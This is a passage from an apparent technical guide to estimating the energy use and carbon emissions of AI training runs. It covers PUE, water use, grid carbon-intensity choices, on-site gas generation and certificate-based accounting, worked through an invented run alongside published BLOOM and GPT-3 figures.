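| Measured power of a similar server | 0.99 kW | 990 MWh | 475 tonnes |
| Chip's rated maximum | 0.7 kW | 700 MWh | 336 tonnes |
| Server's rated maximum | 1.275 kW | 1,275 MWh | 612 tonnes |

The meter reading and the figure from the similar server agree so closely only because the invented run's 1 kW happens to be close to this server's draw. An error of about 11% would be more typical.

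Missing idle time is harder to spot, because a tool that starts and stops with a program records nothing between runs. The server that Latif and colleagues tested drew 1.86 kW when idle, 23% of its power in training. If the invented run's machines stood idle for 100 extra hours while engineers fixed a fault, they would use another 23 MWh. Boettiger Lab publishes two figures for each model, one that includes the hours when the model is loaded but little used and one that excludes them.

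The last mistake is to convert a count of floating-point operations (FPO), the basic arithmetic steps in a computation, directly into energy. The energy per operation varies too much for that, though FPO has some merit for comparing methods across machines. Moving data between memory and processor also takes power, and a chip still draws a lot of power while it waits for data. Dainelli and colleagues cite measurements of two weather models on H100 GPUs, in which one reached 37.2% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed and the other 1.03%. The first model therefore performed about 36 times as many operations per GPU-hour as the second.

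Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, measured how power changes with arithmetic speed in almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU. GPUs processing one example at a time ran below 1.3% of their peak speed but drew about 60% of the power they drew with batches of 128, when they averaged 28–44% of peak. Energy per operation was therefore more than ten times higher with single examples. Enskat and Wiesner could predict power from arithmetic speed to within about 10%, but only after fitting a separate line for each type of GPU. Fitting separate lines for each batch size and number format reduced the error to about 1%. An operation count can therefore support an energy estimate if someone has already calibrated the same chip on similar work.

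### What cloud customers can see

Someone who rents a machine with a whole GPU can usually read that GPU's power, because nvidia-smi comes with the driver and needs no administrator rights. Reading RAPL does need administrator rights, and cloud companies generally hide it from rented virtual machines. They also don't give customers access to the management controller or the rack meters. The customer can therefore measure the GPUs' 600 MWh in the invented run but has to estimate the other 400 MWh. The best estimate comes from published measurements of the same type of server, and the customer should report the measured and estimated parts separately.

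When customers share a GPU, the sensor measures power for the entire card and cannot show how much each customer's program used. On one of its machines, Boettiger Lab assigns all the GPU power to the language model running there and describes the result as an upper limit.

Researchers on university clusters often have no permission to install monitoring software. *Quantifying and Disclosing the Environmental Footprint of AI in Research* (2026) presents a web calculator, built partly for them, that estimates energy use from running time and an assumed power. *Harvesting energy consumption on European HPC systems* (2025) describes Cray supercomputers that let ordinary users read a whole server's power and total energy, which is better information than most paying cloud customers get.

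The cloud companies' carbon dashboards, which *Transparent Screening for LLM Inference and Training Impacts* (2026) lists among its sources, report an account's emissions over a period such as a month, with the provider's own overhead and grid figures already applied. A customer cannot easily work out from them how many kilowatt-hours one training run used. The open-source tool Cloud Carbon Footprint gives estimates for several providers, but it too relies on usage records and assumed power rather than on meters.

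A customer who only sends requests to a model over the internet has no access to the hardware and is billed by the token. Any energy figure has to come from the provider, as Google's figure for Gemini does, or from an outside estimate.

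## Adding the electricity for cooling and power supply

A meter on the servers doesn't measure the electricity that the data centre uses to cool them and supply them with power. The usual way to add it is to multiply the servers' electricity by the site's PUE, a ratio that the Green Grid, an industry association, introduced in 2007. A PUE of 1.1 raises the invented run's 1,000 MWh to 1,100 MWh, a PUE of 1.2 raises it to 1,200 MWh, and a PUE of 1.5 raises it to 1,500 MWh. On a grid that emits 400 g of CO2e per kWh, the run then emits 440, 480 or 600 tonnes.

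### Where the overhead goes

Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and most of the overhead electricity is used to remove that heat from the building. In a typical air-cooled data centre, fans push cool air through the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers), then over coils of cold water, which absorb the heat. Pumps move the water to chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool it again and release the heat outdoors. The chillers' compressors usually use more electricity than the fans or pumps.

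The power supply accounts for most of the rest. Transformers reduce the grid's high voltage, and the current usually passes through an uninterruptible power supply, a set of batteries and converters that keeps the servers running if the grid fails. Both lose some power as heat, which the cooling system must also remove. Backup generators add a little, because operators keep the engines warm and test them regularly.

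*Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (Léobet, Lavallée and Lorré, 2026) breaks down a year's electricity use at Jean Zay, the French supercomputer on which BigScience trained BLOOM. The processors used 15,127 MWh, storage 935 MWh, and cooling and power equipment 5,803 MWh, which gives the site a PUE of 1.36.

Cooling and backup power also cause emissions that PUE cannot capture. Jean Zay leaks about 14 kg a year of a refrigerant that warms the climate 1,430 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. That comes to 20 tonnes of CO2e, although Léobet and colleagues give 15. Diesel for the backup generators adds 2.8 tonnes. The researchers attribute both to the machine's newest section, where cooling and power supply use 1,787 MWh a year. The leaks and diesel add substantially to the section's overhead emissions because that electricity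 emits only 39 tonnes on the very clean French grid. At 400 g per kWh it would emit 715 tonnes, and the leaks and diesel would add little.

### Why PUE varies

Climate affects PUE because a site with cool, dry air can run its chillers less or do without them. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) report in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026* that new data centres routinely reach 1.3 or better where they can cool with outside air or evaporating water. They expect construction in deserts and the subtropics to slow the improvement in the average PUE. Design can matter more than climate, though. Google's *Growing the internet while reducing energy consumption* gives a PUE of 1.10 for Hamina in Finland and 1.12 for one of the company's two sites in Singapore.

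Older data centres tend to have higher PUEs. The survey's average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014 as operators made cheap changes, such as supplying warmer air and keeping the servers' hot exhaust away from their cold intake. Further gains have come mainly from new buildings, but more than a quarter of the survey's respondents work in data centres over 15 years old.

PUE also rises when a data centre is partly empty, because some of the overhead is fixed. Suppose a building designed for 10 MW of servers has a fixed overhead of 1 MW and needs another 0.1 MW for every megawatt the servers draw. Its PUE is 1.2 when it is full but 1.35 with only 4 MW of servers. New sites have the same problem. When Google was testing two data centres in 2008, it sometimes ran all the chillers and fans at once with few servers switched on, which raised their PUE for that quarter.

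### Liquid cooling

The most common rack in the 2026 survey draws 4–5 kW. In Jean Zay's newest section, 14 racks hold 1,456 H100 GPUs and draw nearly 70 kW each on average, including some storage. Cooling them with air would take very powerful fans. For the same rise in temperature, a litre of water carries about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air, so operators of such racks pipe water or another coolant directly to the chips.

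The coolant can be warm, because the chips are much hotter. At Jean Zay, water enters the racks at 30 °C and leaves at 36 °C. Outside air, with some evaporation, can usually cool it back to 30 °C without a chiller. The liquid-cooled section has a PUE of 1.21, which implies about 1.53 for the rest of the site. Liquid cooling may not explain the whole gap, since the rest of the site includes older equipment. A PUE of 1.21 is well above what Google achieves across its data centres.

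Warm water is also easier to reuse. Jean Zay sends about 6,500 MWh of heat a year to a district heating network, enough for around 1,500 new homes. Reusing the heat does not lower its PUE, and the French accounting method that Léobet and colleagues follow gives no carbon credit for it.

### Which value to use

*Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), an early and widely cited estimate of the emissions from training language models, used a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.58, the worldwide average for 2018. Patterson and colleagues describe 1.58, and the 1.59 they use for 2020, as American averages, but both match the Uptime Institute's worldwide figures for those years. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, which estimates the energy that AI models use per session, assumes an American average of 1.45 in 2026 and lets users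 change it.

The 2026 survey's average PUE is 1.52, based on answers from 644 data-centre operators, and it counts a small server building as much as a huge campus. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.36 when each facility is weighted by its capacity. The weighted figure is a better default for a large training run, because most such runs take place in large facilities.

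| PUE | What it describes | Source | The invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | Google's large data centres, 2025 | Google | 1,090 MWh, 436 tonnes |
| 1.36 | World average weighted by capacity, 2026 | Uptime Institute | 1,360 MWh, 544 tonnes |
| 1.45 | American average assumed in 2026 | Sustainable AI Group | 1,450 MWh, 580 tonnes |
| 1.52 | World average per facility, 2026 | Donnellan and colleagues | 1,520 MWh, 608 tonnes |
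| 1.58 | World average per facility, 2018 | Strubell and colleagues | 1,580 MWh, 632 tonnes |

The choice of average also affects companies' claims. Google's *Driving sustainable innovation for society* puts the company's overhead at 83% below the industry average, using the 2025 survey's average of 1.54. The overhead is 75% lower when compared with the capacity-weighted average.

A site's own PUE is better than any average. The survey found that 79% of operators track PUE, and three-quarters of those asked about site-level data share it with customers, governments or other outsiders. If a provider publishes only a company-wide PUE, that figure is a better choice than an industry average.

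### The two figures for GPT-3

Estimates of the emissions from training GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, include both 502 and 552 tonnes, and only the higher figure counts the data centre's overhead. Patterson and colleagues calculated that 10,000 GPUs ran for 14.8 days at an average of 330 W each, including their share of the servers' other components. That comes to about 1,170 MWh, or 502 tonnes at 0.429 kg per kWh. OpenAI reported a PUE of 1.10, which raises the totals to 1,287 MWh and 552 tonnes.

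Luccioni and colleagues list both figures in a table that compares GPT-3 with BLOOM and two other models, with one column excluding PUE and one including it. But the table's energy column gives 1,287 MWh for GPT-3, which already includes the overhead, and 433 MWh for BLOOM, which does not. GPT-3 therefore appears to have used 3.0 times as much energy as BLOOM, but the ratio is 2.7 when overhead is excluded from both. A reader who multiplies the 1,287 MWh by 1.1 again counts the overhead twice and gets 607 tonnes. Rottenberg, Feys and Van der Perre (2026) reprint the table unchanged in *The environmental impact of ICT*. Anyone who publishes an energy figure should state whether it includes PUE.

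### Defects of the ratio

PUE can improve when computing equipment wastes power, for example by sitting idle. Suppose that half of the invented run's 200 MWh of overhead is fixed and half rises in proportion to the servers' electricity. If inefficient servers used 1,200 MWh to do the same work, the overhead would rise to 220 MWh and the total to 1,420 MWh. The site would use 18% more electricity, but its PUE would fall from 1.20 to 1.18.

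Another defect of PUE is that it counts the fans inside servers as computing equipment. If those fans use 50 of the run's 1,000 MWh, and liquid cooling makes them unnecessary without changing the building's overhead, the total falls from 1,200 to 1,150 MWh. The PUE nevertheless rises to 1.21, because the servers now use a smaller share of the total. Donnellan and colleagues advise using PUE to follow one site over time or to find trends in large samples, and warn against using it to compare a few different facilities.

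Annual averages also hide seasonal changes in PUE. At Google's site in Storey County, Nevada, PUE was 1.09 in the first quarter of 2025, 1.22 in the third and 1.14 for the year. The hypothetical run lasts about six weeks, so at that site it would emit 436 tonnes in winter and 488 in summer, but using the annual PUE gives 456 for either season. Even a quarterly figure combines cool nights with hot afternoons, when chillers work hardest and air conditioning elsewhere adds to demand on the grid.

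A company-wide average can be just as misleading about a single site. Among Google's sites with a full year of data, PUE ranges from 1.04 in Lancaster, Ohio, to 1.15 in Storey County. Its new London site recorded 1.26 in the first quarter of 2026. At that PUE, the invented run would emit 504 tonnes, compared with 436 at the company average.

Operators also disagree about what counts as overhead. Google's older page *Helping businesses save energy in the cloud* reports a company-wide PUE of 1.10 and notes that the best site could claim less than 1.06 under a looser interpretation common in the industry. A small difference in PUE between two companies may therefore come from where they placed their meters.

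### Electricity against water

A data centre can lower its PUE by evaporating water, because its chillers then run less or not at all. Evaporation absorbs about 0.7 kWh of heat per litre, so removing all the heat from 1 kWh of computing this way takes about 1.5 litres. Google uses water cooling for this reason and acknowledges that this increases its water use. Where water is scarce, the company looks for alternatives such as air cooling or recycled water.

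Operators report water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of computing electricity. The water can be the amount withdrawn from the supply or the amount consumed, mostly by evaporation. Jean Zay withdraws 3,000 cubic metres a year and consumes 1,500, so its WUE is twice as high when based on withdrawal. Léobet and colleagues give 0.07 litres per kWh, but they divide the water consumed by the site's total electricity. Dividing by computing electricity, as the definition requires, gives 0.09. Both figures are well below the 0.25–0.30 that they cite for French data centres.

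Google's water use is much higher. Google reported in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that its water projects replenished 7.7 billion gallons in 2025, about 78% of its freshwater consumption, which implies that it consumed about 37 billion litres. Its data centres used 42 TWh that year, according to S&P Global (2026). This works out at about 0.9 litres per kWh, but the figure is rough because the water total includes offices and leaves out recycled water.

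A data centre can have a low PUE without using that much water. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency* (2026) compares the twenty largest data-centre operators, thirteen of which publish both measures. Meta had the lowest combination of PUE and WUE, followed by Amazon Web Services, which funded the research. The researchers attribute such results to companies designing the servers, cooling and building together. A company that rents space to many customers has to cool whatever equipment they bring.

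Generating electricity uses water too, so evaporative cooling offsets part of its water consumption by saving electricity. If evaporation lowered the PUE for the invented run from 1.3 to 1.1, it would save 200 MWh, or 80 tonnes of CO2e on the 400 g grid. Cooling would consume about 990 cubic metres of water at Google's rate. French power generation uses 0.86 litres per kWh, so at that rate the electricity saving would avoid about 170 cubic metres. Net water use would be roughly 10 cubic metres for each tonne of CO2e avoided. On a grid that emits 50 g per kWh, the same electricity saving would avoid only 10 tonnes, and net water use would be about 80 cubic metres per tonne.

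## Choosing the carbon intensity of the grid

With overhead included, the invented run uses 1,200 MWh. Multiplying that by the grid's carbon intensity gives 60 tonnes of CO2e at 50 g per kWh, 480 tonnes at 400 g and 768 tonnes at 640 g. Location changes the result far more than a realistic error in PUE does. Two people who agree on the location can still use different intensities, because there are several ways to define a grid's intensity.

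### Working out an average

A grid's average carbon intensity is the average of each plant type's emissions per kilowatt-hour, weighted by that type's share of generation. The table shows this calculation for an invented grid.

| Source | Share of generation | Emissions of the plants (g per kWh) | Contribution (g per kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 40% | 450 | 180 |
| Coal | 22% | 1,000 | 220 |
| Nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar | 38% | 0 | 0 |
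| Whole grid | 100% | | 400 |

Coal supplies 22% of this grid's electricity but causes 55% of its emissions. Replacing half of the coal with wind would lower the grid's carbon intensity to 290 g per kWh, while replacing it with gas would lower the intensity to about 340 g per kWh.

An average calculated this way applies to electricity as it leaves the power stations. Transmission lines lose some of that electricity as heat, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025) lists those losses separately. If the lines lose 5%, power stations must generate 1,263 MWh to deliver the run's 1,200 MWh, and the run's emissions rise from 480 to 505 tonnes.

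### Current values

The EPA publishes a rate for each US region in its eGRID database. The regional rates below come from EPA's *Summary Data* (2025), which covers generation in 2023. The national rate comes from the same database, as republished in Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid* (2025). The IEA gives a world average of 435 g in 2025 and forecasts 360 g in 2030. The energy research group Ember put the 2025 world average at 458 g, down from 543 g a decade earlier, according to Al Jazeera's *Clean electricity meets all new demand, curbing fossil fuels, says Ember*.

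| Grid | Year | Intensity (g per kWh) | The invented run (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of California | 2023 | 199 | 239 |
| Most of Texas | 2023 | 336 | 403 |
| United States | 2023 | 350 | 420 |
| Most of Florida | 2023 | 365 | 438 |
| World (IEA) | 2025 | 435 | 522 |
| World (Ember) | 2025 | 458 | 550 |
| Eastern Wisconsin | 2023 | 639 | 767 |
| Oahu, Hawaii | 2023 | 680 | 816 |

The national average would overstate the emissions of a run in California by about 75% and understate those of a run in eastern Wisconsin by 45%. Units can also cause errors, because the EPA publishes rates in pounds per megawatt-hour, which have to be multiplied by 0.4536 to give grams per kilowatt-hour. Entering California's rate of 438 pounds in a calculator that expects grams would more than double the calculated footprint.

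### Combustion or life cycle

The EPA's rates cover what power stations release when they burn fuel. They are given in CO2e, but in California's rate methane and nitrous oxide add less than half a percent to the carbon dioxide, because only the traces from the chimney are counted. Life-cycle rates also include emissions from extracting and transporting fuel and from building the power stations. On a grid that uses a lot of gas, much of the increase is methane that leaks from wells and pipelines.

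The emissions added by methane leaks depend on the leakage rate and the period over which methane's warming is compared with carbon dioxide's. A gas plant that emits 450 g of carbon dioxide per kWh burns about 164 g of methane. If another 2% leaks on the way to the plant, 3.3 g of methane reaches the air. Over a century, methane warms the climate about 30 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide, so the leak adds about 100 g of CO2e to each kilowatt-hour from gas. On the invented grid, which gets 40% of its electricity from gas, this raises the intensity from 400 to 440 g and the run's emissions from 480 to 528 tonnes. Over 20 years, methane warms the climate about 82 times as much, and the run's emissions rise to about 610 tonnes. The 2% is an assumption, and real leakage varies between gas fields.

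The IEA's world average counts only carbon dioxide from generation, while Ember's is a life-cycle figure in CO2e. Our World in Data's *Lifecycle carbon intensity of electricity generation* (2026) republishes Ember's series, so its national values are also life-cycle rates. The 23 g gap between the two world averages is not an exact measure of upstream emissions, because the two organisations also use different data for the power stations. Mixing the series can mislead. For example, Al Jazeera follows Ember's 458 g with an IEA forecast of about 400 g for the following year, which looks like a fall of 13%. Measured from the IEA's own 435 g, the fall would be 8%.

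A combustion rate covers what power stations emitted to supply a run, and companies use such rates for scope 2. A life-cycle rate covers the warming the electricity caused from the mine or well onwards, so it is better for comparing a gas-heavy grid with a nuclear one. Either kind works for comparing two models, as long as both footprints use the same one.

### Local generation or local consumption

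Grids trade electricity with their neighbours, so some of the electricity a region uses may come from plants elsewhere. Suppose a region generates 80% of the electricity it uses, at 200 g of CO2e per kWh, and imports the rest from a coal-heavy neighbour at 600 g. Its generation average is 200 g and its consumption average is 280 g. For a training run that uses 1,200 MWh, estimated emissions would be 240 tonnes using the generation average and 336 tonnes using the consumption average.

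A consumption average, which accounts for imported power, is the better estimate of the emissions from the electricity a data centre uses. It is harder to calculate because the analyst has to trace flows between regions hour by hour, and a neighbouring region may itself be passing on power from a third. A generation average describes the power stations inside a boundary, and anyone can check it against their reported output. The EPA's regional rates are generation averages. The difference between the two averages matters most for small regions and for places such as California that import a lot of power.

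### A year or an hour

An annual average doesn't show large changes within a day. Suppose a grid with many solar panels emits 200 g per kWh for eight sunny hours a day and 500 g for the other sixteen. A job that runs around the clock has an average intensity of 400 g, while one that runs only in the sunny hours has an intensity of 200 g. The published annual average would probably be a little below 400 g, because it is weighted by generation, which is likely to be higher in the sunny hours. If the grid generates 25% more per hour in that period, the average is 385 g, and a steady load would emit 4% more than an estimate based on the published average.

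Hourly rates show what the grid emitted while a job was running, but using them requires a log of the job's power use over time. Annual rates are enough for a long, steady run or one whose dates nobody recorded. Most tracking tools use averages that do not vary by hour, which *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) lists among the tools' main weaknesses.

In *Measuring the Carbon Intensity of AI in Cloud Instances*, Dodge, Prewitt and colleagues (2022) combined the measured electricity use of several training jobs with estimated marginal emissions rates for different places and times. Training the language model BERT on eight GPUs for 36 hours would have emitted about 7 kg of CO2e in the cleanest region they examined and 26 kg in the dirtiest. The month made little difference within a region. Starting at a better hour could cut the emissions of a very short job by more than 30%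 in several regions, but a delay of up to a day saved less than 2% on a run of about eight days, because a long run passes through clean and dirty hours whenever it starts. Such a delay would also save little on the invented run, which lasts about six weeks.

Annual rates also go out of date. The IEA estimates that the world's average intensity fell by 2.6% in 2024 and 3% in 2025, and forecasts a fall of 3.7% a year to 2030. If a grid's intensity fell at the same rate as the world average, a 2023 rate would overstate its emissions in 2026 by about 10%. Trends on some large grids are also changing. According to Ember's *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026), 2025 was the first year this century in which fossil generation fell in both China and India.

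### Average or marginal

The EPA's total output rates are averages, meant for footprints and inventories. Its non-baseload rates cover mainly the plants whose output rises and falls with demand, so they are a rough substitute for marginal rates. Climatiq's *Electricity supplied from grid (non-baseload)* (2025) describes the non-baseload rates as suitable for estimating how much a cut in electricity use reduces emissions. EPA's *eGRID2007 Version 1.1 Year 2005 GHG Annual Output Emission Rates* advises against using them to calculate a footprint.

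That older table shows how much the choice of rate can matter when deciding where to compute. It gives both rates for California and for the Southwest, a region centred on Arizona and New Mexico. The figures are for carbon dioxide in 2005, so they illustrate the problem but don't describe those grids today.

| | California | Southwest | Saved by moving the invented run to California |
|---|---|---|---|
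| Average rate | 328 g, 394 tonnes | 595 g, 714 tonnes | 319 tonnes |
| Non-baseload rate | 491 g, 590 tonnes | 545 g, 654 tonnes | 64 tonnes |

California had much cleaner power on average, but the plants that adjusted to demand were nearly as dirty as those in the Southwest. A developer who used average rates would have expected a saving five times as large. In principle, the marginal rate is the right one for this decision.

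One objection to marginal rates is that nobody can observe them. A grid operator can record which plants ran, but not which would have run if one data centre had used less power. Analysts therefore estimate the rate, either from how emissions and generation rose and fell together in the past or by simulating the order in which an operator calls on its plants. The methods can disagree, particularly where a region imports power or stores it in batteries. This uncertainty is a weakness, though it affects any estimate of how a decision changes emissions. An average rate avoids it only because it does not measure that change.

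Another objection is that marginal rates do not add up to the grid's total emissions. Suppose a grid generates 600 MWh from dams and 400 MWh from gas plants in one hour, and the gas plants emit 450 g/kWh. The gas plants emit 180 tonnes, so the grid's average rate is 180 g/kWh. If the gas plants also meet any extra demand, the marginal rate is 450 g/kWh. Applying that rate to all 1,000 MWh gives 450 tonnes, two and a half times what the grid emitted. Marginal rates are therefore unsuitable for company accounts, which need to divide up the actual total. The objection does not apply to choosing a location, which does not require adding up every user's emissions.

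A developer choosing a location can therefore reasonably compare the candidates using more than one marginal estimate and trust the ranking only if the estimates agree. Even then, the estimates apply to a temporary job, not a permanent data centre. The developer's published footprint should still use an average rate.

### BLOOM and GPT-3

BLOOM's training emitted about 25 tonnes and GPT-3's about 502, excluding data-centre overhead. Luccioni and colleagues used a grid intensity of 57 g per kWh for BLOOM, which was trained in France, while Patterson and colleagues used 429 g for GPT-3. Calculating each model's emissions at both intensities separates the effect of the grid from the effect of energy use.

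| | At 57 g per kWh | At 429 g per kWh |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 433 MWh | 25 tonnes | 186 tonnes |
| GPT-3, 1,170 MWh | 67 tonnes | 502 tonnes |

Training GPT-3 emitted about 20 times as much carbon as training BLOOM, because it used 2.7 times as much electricity and that electricity was 7.5 times as carbon-intensive. On a logarithmic scale, which suits factors that multiply, the grid accounts for about two-thirds of the gap. The 2.7-fold difference in electricity use is the relevant comparison of the models themselves, since BLOOM would have lost most of its advantage on an American grid.

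Both carbon intensities are less certain than the table suggests. The 429 g per kWh is a US average, not a figure for a particular site. GPT-3's 1,170 MWh would have emitted 233 tonnes at California's 2023 rate and 748 tonnes at eastern Wisconsin's. The French figure depends on the source and the year. Léobet and colleagues' results for the supercomputer that trained BLOOM imply about 22 g per kWh, which would reduce BLOOM's emissions from 25 tonnes to under 10. Unusually long reactor outages in France in 2022, when BLOOM was trained, may explain part of the difference. The use of a different type of emission factor could explain the rest.

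### The largest American data centres

A Harvard team applied regional averages to 403 of the largest data centres in the United States and published the results in *Nature Sustainability* in November 2026. The study's corresponding author describes the method in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026). No public list of these data centres exists, so the team compiled one and checked every site against satellite images. It estimated each site's electricity use from May 2024 to April 2025, modelling several levels of activity because it could not observe the actual level. It then used the EPA's power-station data to determine the mix of plants on each site's regional grid, and assigned emissions to the site in proportion to its electricity use.

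The central estimate is 82 TWh (range 68–99), about 1.8% of American electricity, and 25.7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide (range 21–31). Dividing emissions by electricity gives about 310 g per kWh at both ends of the ranges, so the uncertainty in emissions comes almost entirely from uncertainty about how much electricity the sites used. The team did not measure emissions at any site and could not separate AI from other computing.

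US data centres use slightly cleaner electricity than the national average. EconoTimes' *Study Ties U.S. Data Centers to 25.7 Million Metric Tons of CO2* (2026) reports an intensity of 314 g of carbon dioxide per kWh, compared with 348 g for the country. The study's fuel mix is consistent with the 314 g figure. Gas supplied 38% of the electricity and coal 15%, which gives an average of about 300 g at typical rates of 400 g for gas and 1,000 g for coal. Fossil fuels supplied 54% in total, compared with about 60% of all US generation in 2023.

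Individual sites can differ greatly from the average. About a quarter of the electricity was used on grids more carbon-intensive than the national average, many of them dependent on coal, and a kilowatt-hour in Wyoming caused more than twice the emissions of one in Oregon. Virginia has 142 of the 403 sites and used 21 TWh, about a quarter of the total. The Real News Network's *Largest data centers in US emit as much carbon as Denmark* (2026) attributes half of the emissions to Virginia, Iowa and Ohio. Oregon used 11 TWh, more than Ohio or Iowa, but is not among those three states because it gets more of its electricity from sources other than fossil fuels.

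The factor the study uses counts carbon dioxide from power stations but not methane leaks. At the 2% leakage rate assumed above, leaks from the gas share alone would add about 3 million tonnes. Because the study uses average rates, it cannot show how much emissions would fall if a company moved a data centre from Virginia to Oregon. It also leaves out companies' contracts for clean power, which need separate accounting rules.

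### Data centres that burn their own gas

A regional average does not apply when a data centre generates its own electricity. Feldscher (2026), in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers*, reports that technology companies are building gas-fired power plants alongside hundreds of large American data centres, and that the resulting emissions could reach hundreds of millions of tons in the coming years. The Real News Network describes "islanded" plants, which supply only a data centre and are not connected to the grid.

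The carbon intensity of a gas-fired power plant depends mainly on its efficiency. Burning enough natural gas to release 1 kWh of heat emits about 200 g of carbon dioxide, so dividing 200 by the efficiency gives the grams per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A large plant that uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine can convert about 55% of the heat to electricity, which gives 364 g. A small, simple turbine may convert 35%, which gives 571 g.

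| Supply for the invented run | Intensity (g per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) | With 2% methane leakage (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient gas plant on site | 364 | 436 | 530 |
| Simple gas turbine on site | 571 | 686 | 835 |

A simple turbine therefore has a higher carbon intensity than all the mainland grids in the earlier table except eastern Wisconsin's. Using California's average for a data centre that runs on such a turbine would give 239 tonnes, about a third of the true figure. Operators that keep spare turbines running at low output in case one fails will emit more per kilowatt-hour than the table shows, because turbines are less efficient at part load. Fuel purchase records give a more accurate figure than a turbine's rated efficiency.

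The choice between average and marginal rates matters little at an islanded site, because its turbines run only to power the data centre. A site that uses both its own turbines and the grid has to account for each source separately. If simple turbines supplied 70% of the invented run's electricity and a 400 g/kWh grid supplied the rest, the turbines would emit 480 tonnes and the grid electricity would add 144, for a total of 624 tonnes.

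## Counting purchased clean power

If the developer of the invented run buys clean power, it can report a second total beside the 480 tonnes, possibly as low as zero. The GHG Protocol's 2015 guidance on scope 2 sets out a method for each total. The location-based method, used in the previous section, counts electricity at the average carbon intensity of the grid where the company uses it. The market-based method counts it according to the contracts and certificates the company has bought. According to the GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026), every company must report the location-based total, and must add the market-based one where it has contractual information.

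Published footprints use different methods, which matters when comparing them. The BLOOM and GPT-3 figures are location-based, while Google's carbon figure for a Gemini prompt is market-based.

### Certificates and long-term contracts

A wind farm that generates a megawatt-hour can sell the electricity and, separately, an energy certificate. The certificate gives its owner the sole right to claim that megawatt-hour as renewable. It is called a renewable energy certificate in the United States and a guarantee of origin in Europe. If the developer of the invented run buys 1,200 certificates, one for each megawatt-hour the run used, the run's market-based total is zero.

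The 2015 guidance requires certificates to match the time of electricity use "as closely as possible" and to come from the same market. In practice, according to the GHG Protocol's *Upcoming Scope 2 Public Consultation*, companies use certificates from any time in the same year and from anywhere in a market as large as the European Union, or the United States and Canada together. Patterson and colleagues give the example that a company can cover electricity it used in Georgia in July with wind power from Montana in November.

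A company can buy certificates on their own or as part of a power purchase agreement, a contract to buy a plant's output at a fixed price, usually for many years. Google pays a wind farm a fixed price for its electricity and certificates and sells the electricity on the wholesale market. It then buys its data centre's electricity from the local utility and applies the certificates to that. If the wind farm receives a fixed $30 per megawatt-hour, Google loses $5 when the market price is $25 and gains $10 when it is $40.

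That steady income makes it easier to finance a new wind farm. Google had signed more than 50 such contracts by September 2019 and credits them with over $7 billion of new investment. A company that buys only certificates, often from a plant already running, makes no such commitment.

### Matching by the hour

Annual accounting lets a company cover its night-time use with solar certificates. The invented run draws a steady 1.2 MW. If the developer buys 1,200 MWh from a solar farm that generates only eight hours a day, the farm produces three times what the data centre uses in those hours and nothing in the other sixteen. Annual accounting gives zero emissions. Under hourly accounting, the certificates cover only a third of the run's electricity, and the other 800 MWh emit 320 tonnes at 400 g per kWh.

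A developer can raise the hourly share by adding wind, which often blows at night, or batteries that store the midday surplus. If clean power matched 70% of the run's use hour by hour, generating the remaining 360 MWh would emit 144 tonnes.

Google has used hourly accounting since at least 2020. For each hour, it subtracts the clean power it has bought on the same local grid from the data centre's consumption, and a surplus in one hour does not count towards another. Iowa's strong night winds helped Google reduce the net rate at its data centre there to 0.080 kg per kWh in December 2020, when the local grid emitted 0.478 kg per kWh. The invented run would emit 574 tonnes at the grid's rate and 96 tonnes at the net rate.

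Patterson and colleagues used the Iowa rates to recalculate the footprint of the small language model that emitted 136 kg in an average American data centre. Google's chips and more efficient building reduced the footprint to 18.9 kg at the grid's rate, and its clean-power purchases reduced it to 3.2 kg. Reporting only the 3.2 kg would hide that most of the reduction came from using less electricity.

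A net rate from one site does not apply to another. At Google's Georgia data centre, the gross and net rates differed little or not at all, because there was little clean power to buy locally. In Oklahoma, clean power covered 95.6% of the company's electricity use in 2020.

### Electricity without a certificate

The figure of 144 tonnes uses the grid's average intensity for the uncovered electricity. That understates emissions if other customers have already claimed some of the clean power in the average. The invented grid in the previous section gets 38% of its electricity from nuclear, hydroelectric, wind and solar plants. Suppose it generates 1,000 MWh and certificate buyers claim half of the clean power, or 190 MWh. The other customers use 810 MWh. At the average of 400 g per kWh, they would report 324 of the 400 tonnes that the power stations emitted, and nobody would report the other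 76.

The residual mix corrects this. It is the average carbon intensity of the electricity that no buyer has claimed. In this example it is 400 tonnes divided by 810 MWh, or 494 g per kWh. A company with no certificates would therefore have a higher market-based total than location-based total, 593 tonnes instead of 480 for the invented run.

Many places have no published residual mix, and the 2015 guidance allows companies there to use the grid average instead. The GHG Protocol has proposed replacing that fallback with a fossil-only rate, which would be 645 g on the invented grid. The table shows how these choices affect the run.

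| Method | Electricity that clean power covers | Rate for the rest (g per kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location-based | Not applicable | 400, grid average | 480 |
| Annual certificates for all use | 1,200 MWh | None needed | 0 |
| Hourly matching, solar only | 400 MWh | 400, grid average | 320 |
| Hourly matching, 70% | 840 MWh | 400, grid average | 144 |
| Hourly matching, 70% | 840 MWh | 494, residual mix | 178 |
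| Hourly matching, 70% | 840 MWh | 645, fossil only | 232 |

### Deliverability and new plants

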